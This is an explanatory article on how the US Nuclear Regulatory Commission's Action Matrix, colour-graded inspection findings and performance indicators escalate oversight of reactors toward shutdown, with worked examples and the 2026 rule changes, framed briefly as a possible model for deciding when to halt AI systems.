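# How the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Action Matrix Escalates Toward a Reactor Shutdown, and What It Offers as a Model for Halting AI

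## What the Reactor Oversight Process is and what it replaced

The Reactor Oversight Process (ROP) is the programme by which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) inspects operating power reactors, judges how safely their owners run them and decides what to do when performance slips. It has applied to every operating commercial reactor since April 2000. Its central document is the Action Matrix, a table with five columns. Plants in Column 1 get little beyond routine inspection. Each column to the right brings more inspection and involves more senior officials, up to Column 5, where a plant may not operate. The NRC publishes the table, so owners can see in advance what would move a plant to the next column and what would follow.

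Such a table is an escalation ladder, a published series of triggers and responses that a regulator sets before the events occur. Before 2000, the NRC instead largely decided how to respond to the worst-performing plants case by case. The choice between these approaches also matters for AI, where developers and governments have to settle when a system should stop and who decides.

### The regulator, the licensee and the evidence

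Congress created the NRC in 1974 as an independent agency. Five Commissioners head it, and under them an Executive Director for Operations runs the staff, some of whom work in regional offices. The company licensed to operate a reactor, called the licensee, has the main responsibility for running the plant safely. *Nuclear Regulation* (1997), a report by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), describes how the NRC inspected plants in the 1990s. At least two resident inspectors worked at each site, for up to five years, watching the control room and checking the testing and maintenance of selected equipment. They saw only a small percentage of a plant's activities, so the NRC relied heavily on the licensee to find and report its own faults.

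The ROP divides plant safety and security into seven areas called cornerstones, which are listed in *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morgan Lewis. Three concern the reactor: initiating events (upsets that could start an accident), mitigating systems (equipment that deals with such upsets) and barrier integrity (physical layers that keep radioactive material in). The other four are emergency preparedness, public radiation safety, occupational radiation safety and security.

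Inspection findings are one of two kinds of evidence about the cornerstones. An inspector who notices something that could affect safety or security may label it an issue of concern, and the NRC then screens it to see whether the licensee fell short of what it should have done. If the shortfall is more than minor, it becomes a finding, and the NRC rates its significance by colour, from Green (very low) through White and Yellow to Red. According to NRC's *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2026), one purpose of the inspections is to work out why performance is declining before the decline creates undue risk.

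The other stream consists of performance indicators (PIs), statistics such as the number of unplanned reactor shutdowns, which the licensee submits about three weeks after each quarter ends. The NRC also grades these by colour, against fixed thresholds. Indicators are easy to collect and to compare between plants, but they count events without measuring how serious each one was. NRC's *Technical Basis for Assessment* (2023), which records the reasoning behind the assessment programme, gives the example of an indicator for workers' overexposure to radiation, in which a gross overexposure counts the same as a marginal one. Only an inspection finding registers the difference. Findings depend on what inspectors have time to look at, and that time may shrink. An NRC staff paper to the Commissioners proposes further changes to the ROP that it estimates would cut direct inspection hours by 38 percent.

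### The five columns

Inspection Manual Chapter (IMC) 0305 contains the rules for the Action Matrix. The names below come from its current version, NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026).

| Column | Name | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Licensee Response | Safety objectives fully met; the licensee deals with its own problems |
| 2 | Regulatory Response | Objectives met, with a minimal decline in safety performance |
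| 3 | Degraded Performance | Objectives met, with a moderate decline |
| 4 | Multiple/Repetitive Degraded Cornerstone | Objectives met, with a significant decline |
| 5 | Unacceptable Performance | The plant may not operate |

The printed matrix has a sixth column for plants that are already shut down with serious problems. The NRC includes it for comparison only and oversees those plants under a separate process.

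Most plants stay in the left-hand columns of the Action Matrix. Five of the country's 95 reactors were in Column 2 for 2025 (Davies, 2026, *NRC Annual Assessment Places 5 of 95 US Reactors in Second Performance*).

The NRC changed the criteria for entering Columns 2, 3 and 4 of the matrix on 14 May 2026, according to NRC's *Change Notice 26-022* (2026), so earlier descriptions may be out of date. The NRC still listed the revised version as current in July. Older documents also call Column 3 the Degraded Cornerstone Column.

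### Letters and orders

The NRC sends troubled plants confirmatory action letters (CALs) and orders, which are easy to confuse. A CAL records what the licensee has committed itself to do, for instance in a plan for improving the plant, and does not have the legal force of an order. An order, such as a shutdown order, does not require the licensee's consent. The NRC can use one to modify, suspend or revoke the licence, and the company has no authority to run the reactor without a licence in force.

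The distinction matters because licensees nearly always stop their own reactors, either because their operating rules require it or after pressure from the NRC. By GAO's count in 1997, the NRC had ordered an operating plant to shut down only once, in 1987, after finding control-room staff asleep at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. On other occasions it issued the order after the licensee had already shut down voluntarily, so the licensee could no longer decide by itself to restart.

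### Ratings and the Watch List

Before the ROP, the NRC rated plants through the Systematic Assessment of Licensee Performance (SALP). Every 12 to 24 months, a board of three NRC managers, two from the region and one from headquarters, reviewed a plant's inspection reports, violations, indicators and self-assessments and passed its recommendations to the head of the region. The board rated the plant on broad functions, seven at first and later four. The NRC's basis document for the ROP lists the four as operations, maintenance, engineering and plant support.

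The NRC added a second layer after the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio lost feedwater to its steam generators in 1985. The agency concluded that it had been slow to recognise declining plants, and in 1986 it set up the Senior Management Meeting. About every six months, top staff officials and the regional administrators met to discuss the reactors that worried them most. Beforehand, regional and headquarters managers screened all the reactors and compiled a notebook of data on those they selected. After the meeting, the NRC could send a licensee a "trending letter" warning that performance was slipping, or put the plant on the Watch List. Plants on the list got more inspection and much unwelcome publicity.

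In May 1997 GAO reported that this system was not working. Fourteen plants were then on the Watch List, the most since 1988. Over 11 years, 41 plants (37 percent of the national total) had spent time on it, and 24 had stayed for two years or more. Two units at Browns Ferry in Alabama had been on it for ten years. GAO's main complaint was about which plants the NRC listed and when. The NRC had never precisely defined its criteria. Its managers discussed Salem in New Jersey and Millstone in Connecticut for three to four years before listing them in 1996 and 1997, and they listed Salem only after its owner had shut it down. They never listed Cooper in Nebraska, which stood idle for nine months in 1994 and 1995 because of long-standing safety failures.

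GAO had picked Salem, Millstone and Cooper because two senators were worried about plants in serious decline, so these cases cannot show how often the list missed a bad plant. The consulting firm Arthur Andersen provided better evidence in 1996, when it compared plants for the NRC and found ten unlisted ones with indicators similar to those of listed plants. It also described the selection as highly subjective and said that some of the managers involved were confused about their own role.

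### When to shut down

The NRC already had some rules, set in advance, for stopping a reactor. Each licence includes technical specifications, which state the conditions under which the plant must run and what the operators must do if it falls outside them. If a backup cooling pump fails its test, for example, the reactor may have to stop. The NRC lacked a comparable rule for a plant where many things were slowly going wrong but no single failure required a shutdown. Several current and former inspectors told GAO that they found it hard to tell safe plants from unsafe ones, and that the NRC's shutdown guidance did not cover some situations.

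For example, workers at Millstone found a leak in a high-pressure steam line in May 1993. To avoid shutting down the reactor, they tried about 30 times over 74 days to fix the leak with the plant running. They made it worse, and the reactor had to shut down anyway. According to an inspector assigned to the site, the senior resident inspector had recommended a shutdown, but regional managers overruled him because they saw no regulatory basis for one. The NRC's former Executive Director for Operations told GAO that he would have ordered an immediate shutdown had he known. These accounts are one inspector's recollection and one official's hindsight. Still, officials at three levels of the NRC did not agree on whether to shut the reactor down, and there was no written rule to settle the question.

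The criticism was ten years old by then. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1987) had already found that the NRC had no guidelines for deciding when to shut plants down, and that it had ordered some to stop while leaving others with similar problems alone. (That report speaks of several ordered shutdowns, where the 1997 one counts a single case. The later count leaves out plants that had already stopped, which may explain the difference.)

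The NRC broadly agreed with GAO's 1997 recommendations and accepted that safety margins had fallen at the three plants, but it did not accept that it should have closed them. It held that a reactor's several independent safety systems left an adequate margin even with the deficiencies GAO described. That is a serious argument, but it is hard to reconcile with Salem, where faults that had not justified a shutdown were enough to prevent a restart. Of the 43 deficiencies that the NRC required the licensee to address before restarting the reactors, all but five had been present while the plant was running.

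Fines also cost licensees less than shutdowns did. A fine could reach $110,000 per violation per day, while a day's shutdown cost between $249,000 and $310,000. All the fines the NRC levied in fiscal year 1996 came to $3.7 million, spread over 28 plants, or roughly what one plant would lose in two weeks idle. Licensees could easily absorb the fines and the NRC was reluctant to order shutdowns, so the agency mostly accepted promises. Salem's managers produced one action plan after another, and at one point set up a team to find out why the earlier plans had failed.

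GAO recommended that the NRC set out the range of sanctions, from fines up to involuntary shutdown, that it would impose if a licensee did not resolve its problems within a predetermined time.

### The change to fixed thresholds

The NRC had begun to rethink the system before GAO reported. According to the NRC's own history of the ROP, the Commission told its staff in June 1996 to review the Senior Management Meeting and look for indicators that could justify putting a plant on the Watch List or taking it off. Progress was slow, and in January 1999 GAO still called the agency's oversight inadequate. The NRC piloted a new process that year. On 2 April 2000, it replaced SALP with the ROP at all operating plants (NRC, 2017).

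The designers wanted a system more objective, risk-informed, understandable and predictable than the old one, and the NRC still uses those four goals to evaluate the ROP. To make the system predictable, they decided that indicators and inspection results would each be compared with thresholds set in advance. Crossing a threshold would have a similar meaning for either type of data and lead the NRC to consider a similar range of actions. The staff also decided to reassess a plant whenever new data arrived, whereas SALP assessments could be two years apart.

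The senior managers' job also changed. At the old meeting, they assessed the plants and chose the response. At the annual meeting that replaced it, they review responses that the regional offices have already selected from the matrix. There is still room for judgement, since the NRC says it never meant the matrix to be excessively rigid and allows departures from it with high-level approval. But a manager who wants to treat a plant more gently or more harshly than its column prescribes now has to justify the exception.

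Publishing findings is also part of how the ROP gets licensees to perform well. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NRC took security out of the ROP and stopped publishing security findings. The staff worried that licensees had lost an incentive to perform well because the public could not see the results, so they arranged to notify state and federal officials when a plant's security performance declined. The NRC returned security to the common assessment in 2012 but still withheld the details from the public.

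The designers also wanted a fixed threshold for the last step, but they could not find objective measures of unacceptable performance that they trusted, so they left that decision to the judgement of senior managers. The Action Matrix was meant to make the NRC predictable, yet its last step is discretionary. This raises the question of how far anyone can fix a decision to stop in advance, whether for a reactor that engineers have studied for decades or for an AI system.

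## How findings and indicators are graded by colour

A plant normally leaves Column 1 of the Action Matrix because the NRC has given one of its findings or indicators a colour worse than Green. The NRC grades inspection findings through the Significance Determination Process (SDP), which has several stages and can take most of a year. A short calculation determines the colour of a performance indicator.

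In a hypothetical SDP case, an inspector learns that a backup cooling pump failed to start during a test. Its bearing had seized because the plant's maintenance procedure left out a lubrication step.

### From an observation to a performance deficiency

Under the NRC's *Issue Screening Directions* (2026), an issue of concern becomes a performance deficiency if the inspector finds that it meets two conditions. The problem must have resulted from the licensee's failure to meet a requirement or standard, including one it set for itself. The licensee must also have been reasonably able to foresee and correct the cause, so that it should have prevented the problem.

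In the invented case, the deficiency is the faulty procedure, and the seized pump is the condition it caused. The NRC's *Significance Determination Process* (2026) uses nearly the same example and treats the distinction as fundamental. The SDP therefore grades the risk added by the licensee's poor performance. If an unforeseeable defect had caused the pump to fail, the NRC would give the failure no colour, however dangerous it was, and would deal with it by other means, such as a new rule.

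When a licensee withholds information, wilfully breaks a rule or causes actual harm, the NRC uses a separate process it calls traditional enforcement, which ranks violations by severity level instead of colour. If the same events include a performance deficiency that would be graded no worse than Green, the NRC by default pursues only the enforcement case.

Inspectors can also drop an issue when the licence or the rules are ambiguous, the question would take a lot of staff time to settle, and the problem could not be worse than Green. After the inspection ends, managers review such open issues every week. If the NRC sees no ambiguity, disagreement with the licensee is not enough reason to drop an issue.

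### The new test for "more than minor"

A performance deficiency becomes a finding only if it is more than minor. The NRC changed this test with effect from 18 May 2026.

Under the old guidance, inspectors considered, among other things, whether a deficiency could "reasonably be viewed as a precursor to a significant event" or had the potential to lead to a more significant safety concern. The guidance did not define these terms, and according to NRC's *Summary of the Staff’s Evaluation of the Proposed More-than-Minor (MTM) Screening Criteria*, even inspectors with similar training and experience interpreted them differently. The Green category could also include problems as different as a calculation error that left equipment working and a failure that disabled the same equipment.

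The new test is whether the deficiency had an actual effect, such as a reactor trip, inoperable equipment or a radiation dose. The NRC also moved the criteria out of its general screening guidance and into the SDP procedures for each kind of problem. The inspector therefore starts by assigning the deficiency to a cornerstone, which for the pump is mitigating systems, and then uses the NRC's *Initial Characterization of Performance Deficiencies* (2026) to find the right procedure. In examples given by Morgan Lewis, a deficiency is minor if a safety system stayed operable without any repair, temporary measure, revised procedure or new analysis, and it is a Green finding if the system needed one of those to stay operable. A deficiency is also a Green finding if equipment meant to protect the plant from an earthquake, a flood or severe weather was degraded for more than a day but less than 14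 days. The invented pump would not start, so its deficiency clearly meets the test.

A problem can be serious before it has any effect. The NRC staff recognised that a rigid test could keep inspectors from documenting repeated failures or a large loss of safety margin, especially where the licensee quickly restores the equipment without finding out why it failed. They therefore made exceptions that let an inspector, with agreement from headquarters, record a problem that is new, keeps recurring or seriously erodes the margin. Inspection reports will also list noteworthy problems that fall below Green, so that later inspectors can check the repairs. Licensees must still correct every violation.

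The staff had also considered dropping Green findings altogether. Their first draft of the new test was narrower, and they widened it to cover all inoperable equipment after hearing from colleagues. NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) mentions a formal internal objection to the new screening. The NRC has not made the objection public.

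The new test should make inspectors more consistent, though they must still judge what counts as a "substantial" loss of margin. The staff also offered the reassurance that a yearly engineering inspection could catch hidden problems, but when the Commission approved the changes in March, it told them to hold the 175-hour engineering team inspection every three years. NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026) also calls for an assessment of the cumulative effects, due within 24 months of the final rules under President Trump's 2025 executive order on reforming the NRC. Until then, there will be little evidence about what the new test misses.

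The change affects only the line between Minor and Green. The NRC says it did not change how the agency evaluates findings that may be worse than Green.

### How the NRC puts a number on risk

Once the deficiency counts as a finding, the inspector uses further questions in the same procedure to see whether it is Green. Fires and problems during a shutdown have their own procedures. Many findings are graded Green at this stage. If the pump finding is not, NRC managers may convene an Inspection Finding Review Board to agree on what the deficiency was and how to evaluate it. They must convene one if the staff disagree about the screening. A senior reactor analyst, one of the NRC's risk specialists, then does a detailed risk evaluation.

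The analyst uses a probabilistic risk assessment, a model of the combinations of equipment failures and human errors that could lead to an accident. One of its outputs is the core damage frequency, the estimated number of accidents per reactor-year that would seriously damage the reactor's fuel. A frequency of 1 in 100,000 means one such accident is expected in 100,000 years of operating one reactor. The colour depends on how much the deficiency raises this frequency above the plant's normal level.

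| Colour | Increase in core damage frequency per reactor-year | NRC's wording in June 2025 | NRC's wording in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Up to 1 in 1,000,000 | Very low significance | Very low significance |
| White | Above 1 in 1,000,000, up to 1 in 100,000 | Low to moderate | Low |
| Yellow | Above 1 in 100,000, up to 1 in 10,000 | Substantial | Moderate |
| Red | Above 1 in 10,000 | High | High |

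A second scale is based on the increase in the frequency of large early releases of radioactive material. Its threshold for each colour is ten times lower.

The result depends on how long the equipment was unavailable, which the NRC calls the exposure time. Suppose that losing the invented pump raises the core damage frequency by 1.8 in 10,000 per year for as long as it is out of service. The analyst scales this by the fraction of the year for which the pump was out:

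Increase = 1.8 in 10,000 × (days out of service ÷ 365)

| Time out of service | Increase per reactor-year | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.49 in a million | Green |
| 10 days | 4.9 in a million | White |
| 100 days | 49 in a million | Yellow |
| 365 days | 180 in a million | Red |

For this pump, the colour changes after about 2, 20 and 203 days. The NRC includes repair time in the exposure time, so a slow repair can make the colour worse.

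The wording in the table above has changed, but the numerical limits have not. In June 2025, NRC's *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process* (2025) still described White as low to moderate and Yellow as substantial. The 2026 manual and the NRC rules for the Action Matrix call them low and moderate. A 100-day pump failure rated "substantial" in 2025 is therefore only "moderate" now, at the same risk. The chapter's revision history describes the latest edits as editorial and formatting updates and doesn't explain the new words. They also fit poorly with the rest of the definition, since the NRC still associates Yellow with a "significant reduction in safety margin". Anyone comparing findings from different years should therefore use the numerical values rather than these descriptions.

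The risk figures are uncertain because a model has to estimate how often rare failures occur and how well operators would respond under stress, and there are few real accidents to check it against. Each of the middle colours spans a factor of ten, which gives some protection against small errors but not against large ones. In the invented case, the 10-day outage is White, but the correct colour would be Green if the model overstated the effect of losing the pump by a factor of five, or Yellow if it understated the effect by slightly more than a factor of two.

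The NRC responds that its approach is "risk-informed", meaning that it weighs qualitative information as well as the calculated number, rather than "risk-based", where the calculation alone would decide. When the usual tools cannot give a usable estimate, staff can use a separate procedure, explained in NRC's *Technical Basis for the Significance Determination Process (SDP) Using Qualitative Criteria*. They generally need a planning meeting of senior decision-makers first. This is sensible, but it replaces an uncertain calculation with judgement, which the ROP was supposed to reduce. A better defence may be that the SDP measures a change within the same model. An error in a part of the model unrelated to the pump appears both before and after the failure, so it largely cancels out.

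The average number of greater-than-Green findings per year has been about 70 percent lower since 2015 than from 2000 to 2014. The NRC staff attribute much of this fall to plant modifications that reduce the risk from any given equipment failure. The same maintenance mistake can therefore get a milder colour at a plant that has added backup equipment. That is correct if the colour is meant to measure risk, but it means that a fall in greater-than-Green findings does not show that licensees are making fewer mistakes.

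### The review panel, the conference and the appeal

A Significance and Enforcement Review Panel of NRC decision-makers must review any finding that an analyst proposes to grade White, Yellow or Red. If the panel decides the finding is Green, the review ends there. Otherwise its decision is preliminary, and the licensee may respond in writing or at a public meeting called a regulatory conference. At this stage the panel can also call a finding "greater than Green" without choosing between White, Yellow and Red.

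Since May 2026, the NRC has been able to offer the licensee a "choice call" before issuing the preliminary decision. According to Morgan Lewis, a licensee that has nothing to add can use the call to go straight to the final decision. If the licensee responds, NRC staff review its arguments and issue a final letter with the colour and their reasons.

A single assumption can change a finding's colour. Suppose the NRC believes that the hypothetical pump was unavailable for 30 days, but the licensee produces records to show that it was only 15. The NRC's figure gives an increase of about 15 in a million, which is Yellow, while the licensee's gives about 7 in a million, which is White. The licensee knows its plant best and has an obvious interest in the lower figure, so the dispute could turn into a long negotiation.

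The NRC tries to limit this by basing its decisions on the "best available information", meaning information that is ready to use when the decision is made. If the licensee cannot supply more within a reasonable period, the panel decides without it. In 2018 the NRC also introduced the review boards described above, and one manager now speaks for the agency to the licensee. These steps make it harder to delay a decision, but they do not settle which assumption is right.

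A licensee that disagrees with the final colour can appeal. The NRC will consider the appeal further only if it meets the conditions in a separate procedure, so repeating the earlier argument may not be enough. NRC's *Table of Contents* (2026) shows that the November 2024 version of that procedure was still in force in late August, so the May reforms did not change it. The SDP has no equivalent appeal for neighbours of the plant who think a colour is too mild. NRC staff who disagree with a screening result can take it to a review board.

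The NRC aims to issue the final decision within 255 days of identifying the issue, though complex cases may take longer. If the inspector found the pump problem on 10 January, a decision on 22 September would still be on time. The NRC does not use the finding to place the plant in a column until it has made the colour final and told the licensee, so a plant with a probable Red finding could spend more than eight months in Column 1.

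The NRC's defence is that it has other ways to respond besides the Action Matrix. The plant's technical specifications still apply, so the reactor may have to shut down over the pump long before anyone gives the problem a colour. The NRC assesses the risk of a serious event separately and can send a special team to inspect it. The rules for the matrix also leave the agency free to take any action that safety requires. This is a good defence for a broken pump, which operators can see and repair. It is weaker for a plant whose management is getting worse, because the NRC may not look more closely until a colour prompts it to.

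### Findings without a risk calculation

For emergency preparedness, radiation safety and security, the NRC sets rules that link types of failure to colours, because core damage frequency is of little use for grading an untrained emergency team or an unlocked gate.

Emergency preparedness findings concern either a failure to comply with the federal planning standards or a mistake during an actual emergency. The NRC treats some of the standards as especially significant for risk, and failing to meet one of these can lead to a worse colour even if no accident has happened.

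To assess the public's exposure to radiation, the inspector looks at how the plant controls its releases, monitors the surrounding environment, and tracks and transports radioactive material. The NRC's *Public Radiation Safety Significance Determination Process* (2026) provides decision diagrams for these areas. The inspector follows the branches that fit the facts until they end in a colour, and if several outcomes apply, the highest one counts. The corresponding rules for workers cover overexposure, poor planning of work in radioactive areas and the loss of the plant's ability to measure doses.

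Security has its own grading system, set out in NRC's *Baseline Security Significance Determination Process for Power Reactors* (2026), which covers physical protection, the control of nuclear material and the protection of sensitive information. The NRC does not publish its procedures for grading cyber security or mock attacks on plants, so outsiders cannot check how it reaches those colours. According to NRC's *Technical Basis for the Baseline Security Significance Determination Process* (2026), security grading is meant to identify declining performance early enough to increase oversight before performance becomes unacceptable.

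These methods avoid the uncertainty of a risk model, but they make findings harder to compare. A White security finding and a White pump finding can have the same effect on a plant's column, although no common unit shows that they are equally serious. It helps that the NRC defines each colour in words, based on the remaining safety margin, but the agency still has to decide where to set each threshold, and it has moved some of them. The NRC staff acknowledge that part of the fall in greater-than-Green findings came from re-evaluating the security thresholds.

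### How the indicators work

Performance indicators need no review panel. One of them counts unplanned scrams, which are rapid shutdowns of the reactor. Since a reactor that runs for more hours has more chances to scram, the indicator is a rate:

Indicator = (unplanned scrams in the last four quarters × 7,000) ÷ hours critical in the same four quarters

A reactor is critical when it sustains a nuclear chain reaction, and 7,000 hours is about 80 percent of a year. Under the long-standing thresholds, a value up to 3 is Green, above 3 and up to 6 is White, above 6 and up to 25 is Yellow, and above 25 is Red.

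A reactor with four unplanned scrams in 8,000 critical hours has an indicator value of 4 × 7,000 ÷ 8,000 = 3.5, which is White. With three scrams, it would have stayed Green, at 2.6. It would have needed seven to reach Yellow and 29 to reach Red. Any regulator would step in before a reactor had 29 scrams in a year, so the Red threshold has very little practical effect.

Because the indicator covers four quarters, it can also return to Green as old scrams drop out of the count. If it recovers before inspectors finish the extra inspection it triggered, the NRC issues a "parallel" finding of the indicator's earlier colour so that the plant doesn't escape attention.

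The indicators are quick and leave little room for argument, but they rarely leave Green. Part of the reason is that the industry has improved. The average number of scrams per year since 2020 is about half what it was in the first five years of the ROP, although scrams rose slightly in 2023 and 2024. The NRC staff reasonably take the long-term fall as a sign of better performance. But thresholds that could separate good plants from bad ones in 2000 are now less useful for distinguishing between plants.

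In June 2025 the NRC staff proposed to deal with this through the first comprehensive review of the indicators since 2006. They wanted to use the large amounts of data that licensees already collect to develop new indicators for every cornerstone. Once those were in place, they would decide which inspections they still needed in areas the indicators did not cover.

The staff gave up the plan soon after starting. Industry representatives told them that the NRC already had access to the plant data and could use it to direct inspections without creating new indicators. The staff concluded that a complete revision would not bring the expected benefits and went ahead with reducing inspections first. They planned instead to review the indicators case by case, beginning in January 2026.

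The industry's argument holds for planning inspections, but it does not solve the problem with the thresholds. An indicator has a published limit, and crossing it can move a plant to another column whether or not anyone at the NRC is worried. Data without such a limit may alert an inspector, but it changes the plant's column only if the inspector finds a performance deficiency and takes it through the SDP.

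## How coloured inputs place a plant in a column

Once the NRC has made an input's colour final, the regional office places the plant in a column mostly by counting. It matches the White, Yellow and Red inputs that were open at the same time to a short list of criteria. Deciding when an input starts and stops counting, and which inputs to leave out, is harder.

### The criteria since May 2026

The current NRC criteria took effect on 14 May 2026.

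| Column | Inputs that place a plant there |
|---|---|
| 1 | Only Green inputs, or White findings that the licensee identified itself |
| 2 | Any number of other White inputs |
| 3 | One Yellow input |
| 4 | Two or more Yellow inputs, or one Red |
| 5 | No colour count; the NRC judges whether performance is unacceptable |

A plant can skip columns. One Red finding moves it from Column 1 straight to Column 4. Once a plant has a Yellow input, White inputs don't change its column, so a plant with one Yellow and four Whites is in Column 3, just like a plant with the Yellow alone. The column also doesn't depend on which cornerstones the inputs belong to, although a licensee with several Whites in the same cornerstone has to look for causes they share. The rules still use the term "degraded cornerstone", but it now means only a cornerstone with one Yellow input.

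The new entry for Column 1 fits poorly with the rest of the matrix, which still describes plants there as having "fully met" the cornerstone objectives. A plant can now be in Column 1 with several White findings, as long as the licensee found the problems. Each finding may have raised the plant's estimated core damage frequency by up to 1 in 100,000 per year. Anyone comparing plants by column would have to look for these findings separately.

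### How many Whites used to be enough

Until December 2015, two White inputs in the same cornerstone made it degraded and put the plant in Column 3. That month the Commission raised the number to three. The ROP groups its seven cornerstones into three strategic performance areas (reactor safety, radiation safety and security), and according to the NRC staff in June 2025, three Whites in one area were enough for Column 3, even if they were in different cornerstones. Since May 2026, White inputs alone cannot put a plant in Column 3, however many there are.

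The table below applies each version to the same plants. All the inputs are findings open at the same time, and NRC inspectors identified all of them except those in the last column.

| Period | What made a cornerstone degraded | Two Whites in one cornerstone | Three Whites in one cornerstone | Three Whites, all identified by the licensee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before December 2015 | Two Whites or one Yellow | Column 3 | Column 3 | Column 3 |
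| December 2015 to May 2026 | Three Whites or one Yellow | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 3 |
| Since 14 May 2026 | One Yellow | Column 2 | Column 2 | Column 1 |

The plant in the last column of the table has moved furthest. Its three findings would have put it in Column 3 in April 2026 but left it in Column 1 a month later, even though neither the equipment nor the way the licensee ran the plant had changed.

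The word "Repetitive" in Column 4's full name, Multiple/Repetitive Degraded Cornerstone, refers to another rule the NRC has dropped. A "repetitive degraded cornerstone" was one that had stayed degraded for more than five consecutive quarters. When the sixth quarter began, the NRC would write to the licensee and move the plant to Column 4, even if nothing else had got worse. The rule dealt with licensees that left a moderate problem unsolved for well over a year. It also meant that White inputs alone could in principle move a plant to Column 4, if enough of them stayed open for long enough. The NRC revised the definition in November 2014.

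The current criteria for Column 4 do not include this trigger, but the column's name still includes the word "repetitive", and the section on quarterly reviews still contains the old instruction to send a letter in the sixth quarter. The entry criteria presumably take precedence, in which case a plant with a single Yellow finding could stay in Column 3 indefinitely. The staff told the Commissioners in 2025 that the criteria for Column 4 would not change, but the NRC revision history lists them among the criteria revised in May 2026.

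### When an input starts and stops counting

When the NRC makes a finding's colour final, it backdates the finding. The start date is usually the date of the exit meeting, where inspectors present their results to the licensee at the end of an inspection. For findings in the resident inspectors' quarterly reports, it is the last day of the quarter. The finding then counts from the first day of the quarter that contains its start date.

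If inspectors present a problem at an exit meeting in May and the NRC decides in August that it is White, the finding counts from 1 April. The hypothetical pump finding, which the NRC graded in September, would count from 1 January if it appeared in the first quarter's report. The NRC would then place the plant in a higher column from that date.

Backdating stops a slow grading process from hiding problems that existed at the same time, though it can't bring forward an inspection that should have started in January. The NRC manual gives an example in which backdating retroactively puts a plant in Column 4. The version below adds invented dates.

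1. On 1 January, a plant is in Column 3 because it has one open Yellow finding.
2. On 15 February, the plant passes the supplemental inspection for that finding, and the finding closes.
3. On 20 March, inspectors finish a different inspection. At the exit meeting they tell the licensee about an apparent violation that may be worse than Green.
4. On 20 June, the NRC decides that the new finding is Yellow. Its start date is 20 March, so it counts from 1 January.

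Both Yellow findings now count for the first quarter. The plant therefore meets the criterion for Column 4 from 1 January, although the first finding had closed four months before the NRC finalised the second as Yellow. The NRC must schedule its most demanding supplemental inspection, and the plant stays in Column 4 at least until it passes that inspection.

The first finding closed on 15 February and the second started on 20 March, so they overlap only because findings are counted from the start of the quarter. If the inspectors had held their exit meeting in early April, the second finding would have counted from 1 April and the plant would have been in Column 3. A short delay in an inspection can therefore decide whether a plant faces a Column 3 or a Column 4 response. Any rule with cut-off dates produces some cases like this, and this rule at least errs on the side of more oversight.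 The physical fault behind the second finding may also have existed long before inspectors noticed it.

A finding stops counting toward a plant's column on the date of the exit meeting for the relevant supplemental inspection, if the licensee has met all of the inspection's objectives. The NRC confirms this later in a report and a letter. If the licensee falls short, the finding stays open and the inspectors return. A plant with several inputs stays in its higher column until it passes the inspection for that column, even if it has already dealt with the smaller problems.

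Until May 2023, findings also had to remain in the matrix for at least four quarters. Without that minimum, a licensee that fixes a problem quickly can close the finding sooner. This rewards prompt repairs, but it also makes findings less likely to overlap. A plant that has one serious problem after another may never have two inputs open at the same time if it fixes each one quickly.

Indicators follow the calendar more closely, since each quarterly result counts for the whole of the quarter it covers. If the NRC can see in advance that an indicator will cross a threshold, it may start planning an inspection, but it does not move the plant to another column until it has reviewed and posted the final figures. After a successful supplemental inspection, an indicator stops counting even if it is still White, so the NRC's website can show a White indicator for a plant in Column 1. If the same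 indicator later turns Yellow, the plant goes to Column 3.

Most of these rules matter less now. When White inputs could add up, an overlap of a few weeks could move a plant to Column 3. Today the date of a White input affects only how long the plant stays in Column 2, and overlaps change the column only when there is more than one Yellow input.

### One problem, two inputs

A single failure can produce both a finding and a worse value for an indicator. The NRC does not count both if they have the same underlying cause. It works out what colour the indicator would be without the shared failure.

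For example, a reactor with seven unplanned scrams in 8,000 critical hours has a scram indicator of 6.1, just above the Yellow threshold of 6. Suppose the maintenance error behind one of those scrams also led to a Yellow finding. When the NRC places the plant in a column, it leaves that scram out of the indicator, which lowers it to 5.25, or White. The plant then has one Yellow and one White and goes to Column 3, whereas two Yellows would have put it in Column 4. With eight scrams, the indicator would be Yellow even with one left out, so both Yellows would count. The published colour of the indicator doesn't change in either case.

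The NRC applies this rule only between a finding and an indicator. If one failure pushes two indicators over their thresholds, both count. When the staff can choose which inputs to leave out, they must use the combination that puts the plant in the higher column.

### Problems that the licensee found

The matrix has long had an exemption for what the NRC calls old design issues, such as an error in an engineering calculation that someone made decades ago. To qualify, the problem must meet four conditions:

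- The licensee found it through a voluntary effort, such as rechecking the plant's original design.
- The licensee has corrected it or will do so within a reasonable time, and has looked for similar errors.
- Its recent routine tests and quality checks were unlikely to find it.
- It does not reflect a deficiency in the licensee's current programmes or procedures.

A finding that meets all four, even a Red one, does not combine with other inputs. In another example from the manual, a plant has a Yellow indicator and a Yellow old design issue. It goes to Column 3 because of the indicator, whereas two ordinary Yellows would put it in Column 4. The NRC still grades the problem, publishes its colour and inspects the repair. A regional division director authorises the exemption after consulting headquarters.

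This exemption makes sense because the matrix is supposed to measure how well a licensee runs its plant now, and an old calculation error reveals little about that. Licensees would also have a reason not to look for such errors if finding one could move the plant to a worse column.

The new exemption has a similar purpose but is much broader. It covers any White finding that the licensee identified, even if the problem is recent or results from the licensee's current maintenance or training. The licensee must still work out the cause and put the problem in its corrective action programme, the system it uses to track and repair faults. The NRC then checks the result during a routine inspection instead of a supplemental one. The exemption does not cover Yellow or Red findings, even if the licensee identified them.

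The NRC staff estimate that about 20 percent of White findings from 2015 to 2024 could have qualified. The figure is approximate because older inspection reports do not always make clear who deserved credit. It may also not predict the future share well, since licensees now have more reason to claim credit.

Such claims will sometimes be hard to judge. The pump in the earlier example failed during a test that the licensee ran, so the licensee could say that it found the fault. An inspector could reply that the bearing had already seized and that the failure was self-revealing. For old design issues, the NRC does not treat a self-revealing problem as licensee-identified. The list of definitions in IMC 0305 has no entry for a licensee-identified White finding, although the NRC Commissioners told the staff to define the term clearly in the inspection manual. The staff had said they would add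 guidance to the screening process for findings.

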